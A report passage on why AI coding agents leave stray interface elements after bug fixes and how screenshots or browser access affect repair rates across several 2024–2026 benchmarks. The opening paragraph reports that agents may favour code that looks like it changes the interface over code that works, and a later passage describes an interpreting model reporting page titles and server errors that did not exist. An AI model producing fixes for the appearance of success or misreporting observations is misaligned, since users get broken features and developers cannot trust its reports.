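Sometimes a new element makes a fix look as though it worked. If a user complains that nothing happens when they press Save, adding the word "Saved" beside the button resolves the complaint, whether or not the note reached the server. The word may also stay on the screen while the user types new, unsaved text. DAPLab provides some evidence for this explanation, reporting that agents may favour code that appears to change the interface over code that works.

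Debugging aids are another likely source of unwanted elements. To find a fault, an agent might print a value in the corner of the page, draw a red outline around a box or add a button that triggers the failing step. If the agent forgets to remove these before finishing, no test fails, because the feature still works.

A fix can also cover a fault with an overlay, an element that sits on top of others. Suppose a table shows wrong figures for a second while its data loads. A panel reading "Loading…" hides them, but if one request never finishes, the panel never goes away. Even an invisible overlay can block clicks on the buttons underneath.

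*DesignBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to counting the elements that fixes leave behind. It collected 111 web pages with display faults. About 18% of the faults were elements that covered other elements, a category that includes dialogs blocking the content. But the paper classified faults by appearance, not origin, so the figure doesn't show how many came from an earlier fix.

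The most stubborn leftovers come from settings saved in the browser. Websites can keep small pieces of text in a store called `localStorage`, which survives when the user closes the page. Suppose a fix saves the banner's state there, so that the warning is still visible after a reload:

```javascript
localStorage.setItem("saveFailed", saveFailed);

if (localStorage.getItem("saveFailed")) {
  banner.hidden = false;
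}
```

The store holds only text, so `false` becomes the word "false", and JavaScript treats any non-empty text as true. After the first attempt to save, the banner appears on every later visit, even if every save succeeds. If the developer renames the setting and corrects the check, the old value stays in users' browsers but does no harm. If the developer corrects only the line that writes the setting, users who don't save anything new will keep seeing the banner, but a developer who tests in a fresh browser won't see it.

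Because of how browsers work, a fix can leave unwanted elements on the screen in any of these ways, but apart from DAPLab's observations, this report has no evidence of how often assistants' fixes do so.

### Do screenshots help?

If agents leave unwanted elements behind because they can't see the screen, giving them a screenshot should help. Researchers can test this with *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), a set of 619 repair tasks from 17 JavaScript projects, with images in the bug reports. Human annotators judged the images essential for diagnosing the bugs. *FailureMem* (2026) cites the benchmark's figure that more than 83% of the tasks cannot be solved without the visual information.

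Later comparisons found much smaller effects. In *MM-IssueLoc*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked systems to find the files that needed changing for 652 bug reports that included images. An answer counted as correct only if the system's top five files included every file in the real fix. With the OpenHands agent, adding the images raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 39.0% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 38.3% to 37.4%. The largest gain for any agent in this comparison was 2.7 percentage points.

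The images did contain useful information. When Zhan and colleagues replaced them with written descriptions, scores rose in four of six combinations of model and search method, in one case from 25.7% to 35.0%, and fell in the other two. Some models apparently have trouble extracting the relevant facts from a picture. *VisualRepair* (2026) points to one possible reason, that bug screenshots can include large areas unrelated to the fault.

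Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-PolyVision*, measured complete repairs on 48 public tasks, each with at least two images or videos. Six models received the same bug report with and without the images:

| Model | Repaired without images | Repaired with images |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 39.6% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 20.8% |
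| Qwen3.8-Max | 18.8% | 29.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

These figures do not show that images make models worse. Many runs ended early because of technical failures, which counted as failed repairs, and a single task changes a score by about two percentage points. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the scores as descriptive. The images may also repeat what the written report already says. On ten tasks that the researchers examined more closely, Qwen3.8-Max repaired seven or eight whether it received all the images, one or none.

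*DesignBench* reached a similar conclusion with older models. The models were better at changing pages and repairing display faults when given only the code than when given only an image, and adding the image to the code helped little.

It is hard to tell from a screenshot that a warning banner is left over, because the image can't show that the last save succeeded. A user who writes "the warning stays after the note has saved" supplies that fact, and the screenshot then adds little.

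### Does using the page help?

An agent with a browser can make a save fail, try again and see what remains on the screen. *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this kind of work, using 200 real bugs from 200 web applications. Each bug appears only after a series of user actions. The agents received the code, a running copy of the application and a request to find and fix problems in one area of it, but they weren't told what was wrong.

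Agents almost never used the browser unless the instructions asked them to test the application like a real user. Unprompted, GPT-5.6 Luna used it in only 2 of the 200 tasks and GLM 5.3 in 6. When asked, both used it in every task. GLM's success rate rose from 31.5% to 43.5%, but Luna's rose only from 39.5% to 42.0%, a difference of five tasks. The usual problem may therefore be that agents don't check the screen, even when they can.

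Agents that looked at the screen did not always fix the bug it showed. In one task, a user of Focalboard, a project-planning tool, shared a board with a colleague, but the board never appeared in the colleague's sidebar. Yao and colleagues examined four agents that had all reached the empty sidebar. Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 recognised the bug and fixed it. Claude Opus 5 decided the behaviour was intended, because the existing tests expected it, and GPT-6 Astra moved on without comment. An agent could dismiss a leftover banner in the same way, particularly if a test requires the banner to appear.

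Across 14 agents, 75% of attempts reached the faulty feature, but only 50% identified the faulty behaviour. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that all the models tested were poor at discovering bugs in 102 web applications written by AI, even with tools for operating the browser.

Five agents passed between 35% and 51.5% of the *SWEeper-Bench* tasks without a description of the bug, but each passed about 96% when the request explained the fault and the expected behaviour. This is encouraging for anyone who can see a stuck banner and describe it. But Yao and colleagues chose bugs that were obvious once seen and easy to reproduce, so agents may do worse with vaguer complaints.

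The 96% doesn't rule out new leftover elements either. After each repair, a separate agent used the application and checked that the bug was gone and that nearby features still worked. Its instructions set out specific steps and results, so it could have missed an extra banner that didn't interfere with them. The same benchmark could count leftover elements if it included a check for anything on the page that wasn't there before.

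In *Coding with Eyes*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested separately how much seeing a running program helps AI agents find faults and fix them. Their system used Gemini 3 Flash to build 984 desktop applications from pictures and written instructions. When it debugged from text alone, 24.8% of the applications passed every check. Letting one agent operate the running program and look for faults raised this to 27.6%. Also giving a screenshot of each fault to the agent fixing the code raised it only to 28.3%. Seeing the program therefore helped more with finding faults than with fixing those another agent had already described.

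*WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) used a browser after a first attempt had failed. One script clicked through the page and measured what it displayed, and another checked the files and the server. The coding model then received the measurements along with the test errors. MiniMax M2.7 succeeded on 57.6% of its second attempts with both, compared with 45.1% with the test errors alone.

The same kind of help didn't benefit a stronger model, GLM-5, which completed 44.5% of all tasks within two attempts without the measurements and 37.7% with them. The drop is within the normal variation between runs, but judging from the logs, extra information could do harm. Some scripts examined the wrong address, and others detected a real symptom but reported the wrong cause, which led GLM-5 to change working code.

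An earlier version of the system had a language model interpret the measurements before passing them on. On a calculator project, that model reported a page title and server errors that did not exist, and the number of tasks solved on the first attempt fell from 11 of 20 to 4. The final version passed on the raw measurements.

Yang, Yang and Liu also had two graduate students replace the scripts. The students looked at the page and described what was wrong. The coding model recovered 62% of the failed tasks with one student's help and 44% with the other's. Two students are too few to draw firm conclusions from, but the more successful student gave specific descriptions, such as "the right bar is not stacked at the bottom", while the other sometimes wrote little more than that the page seemed fine.
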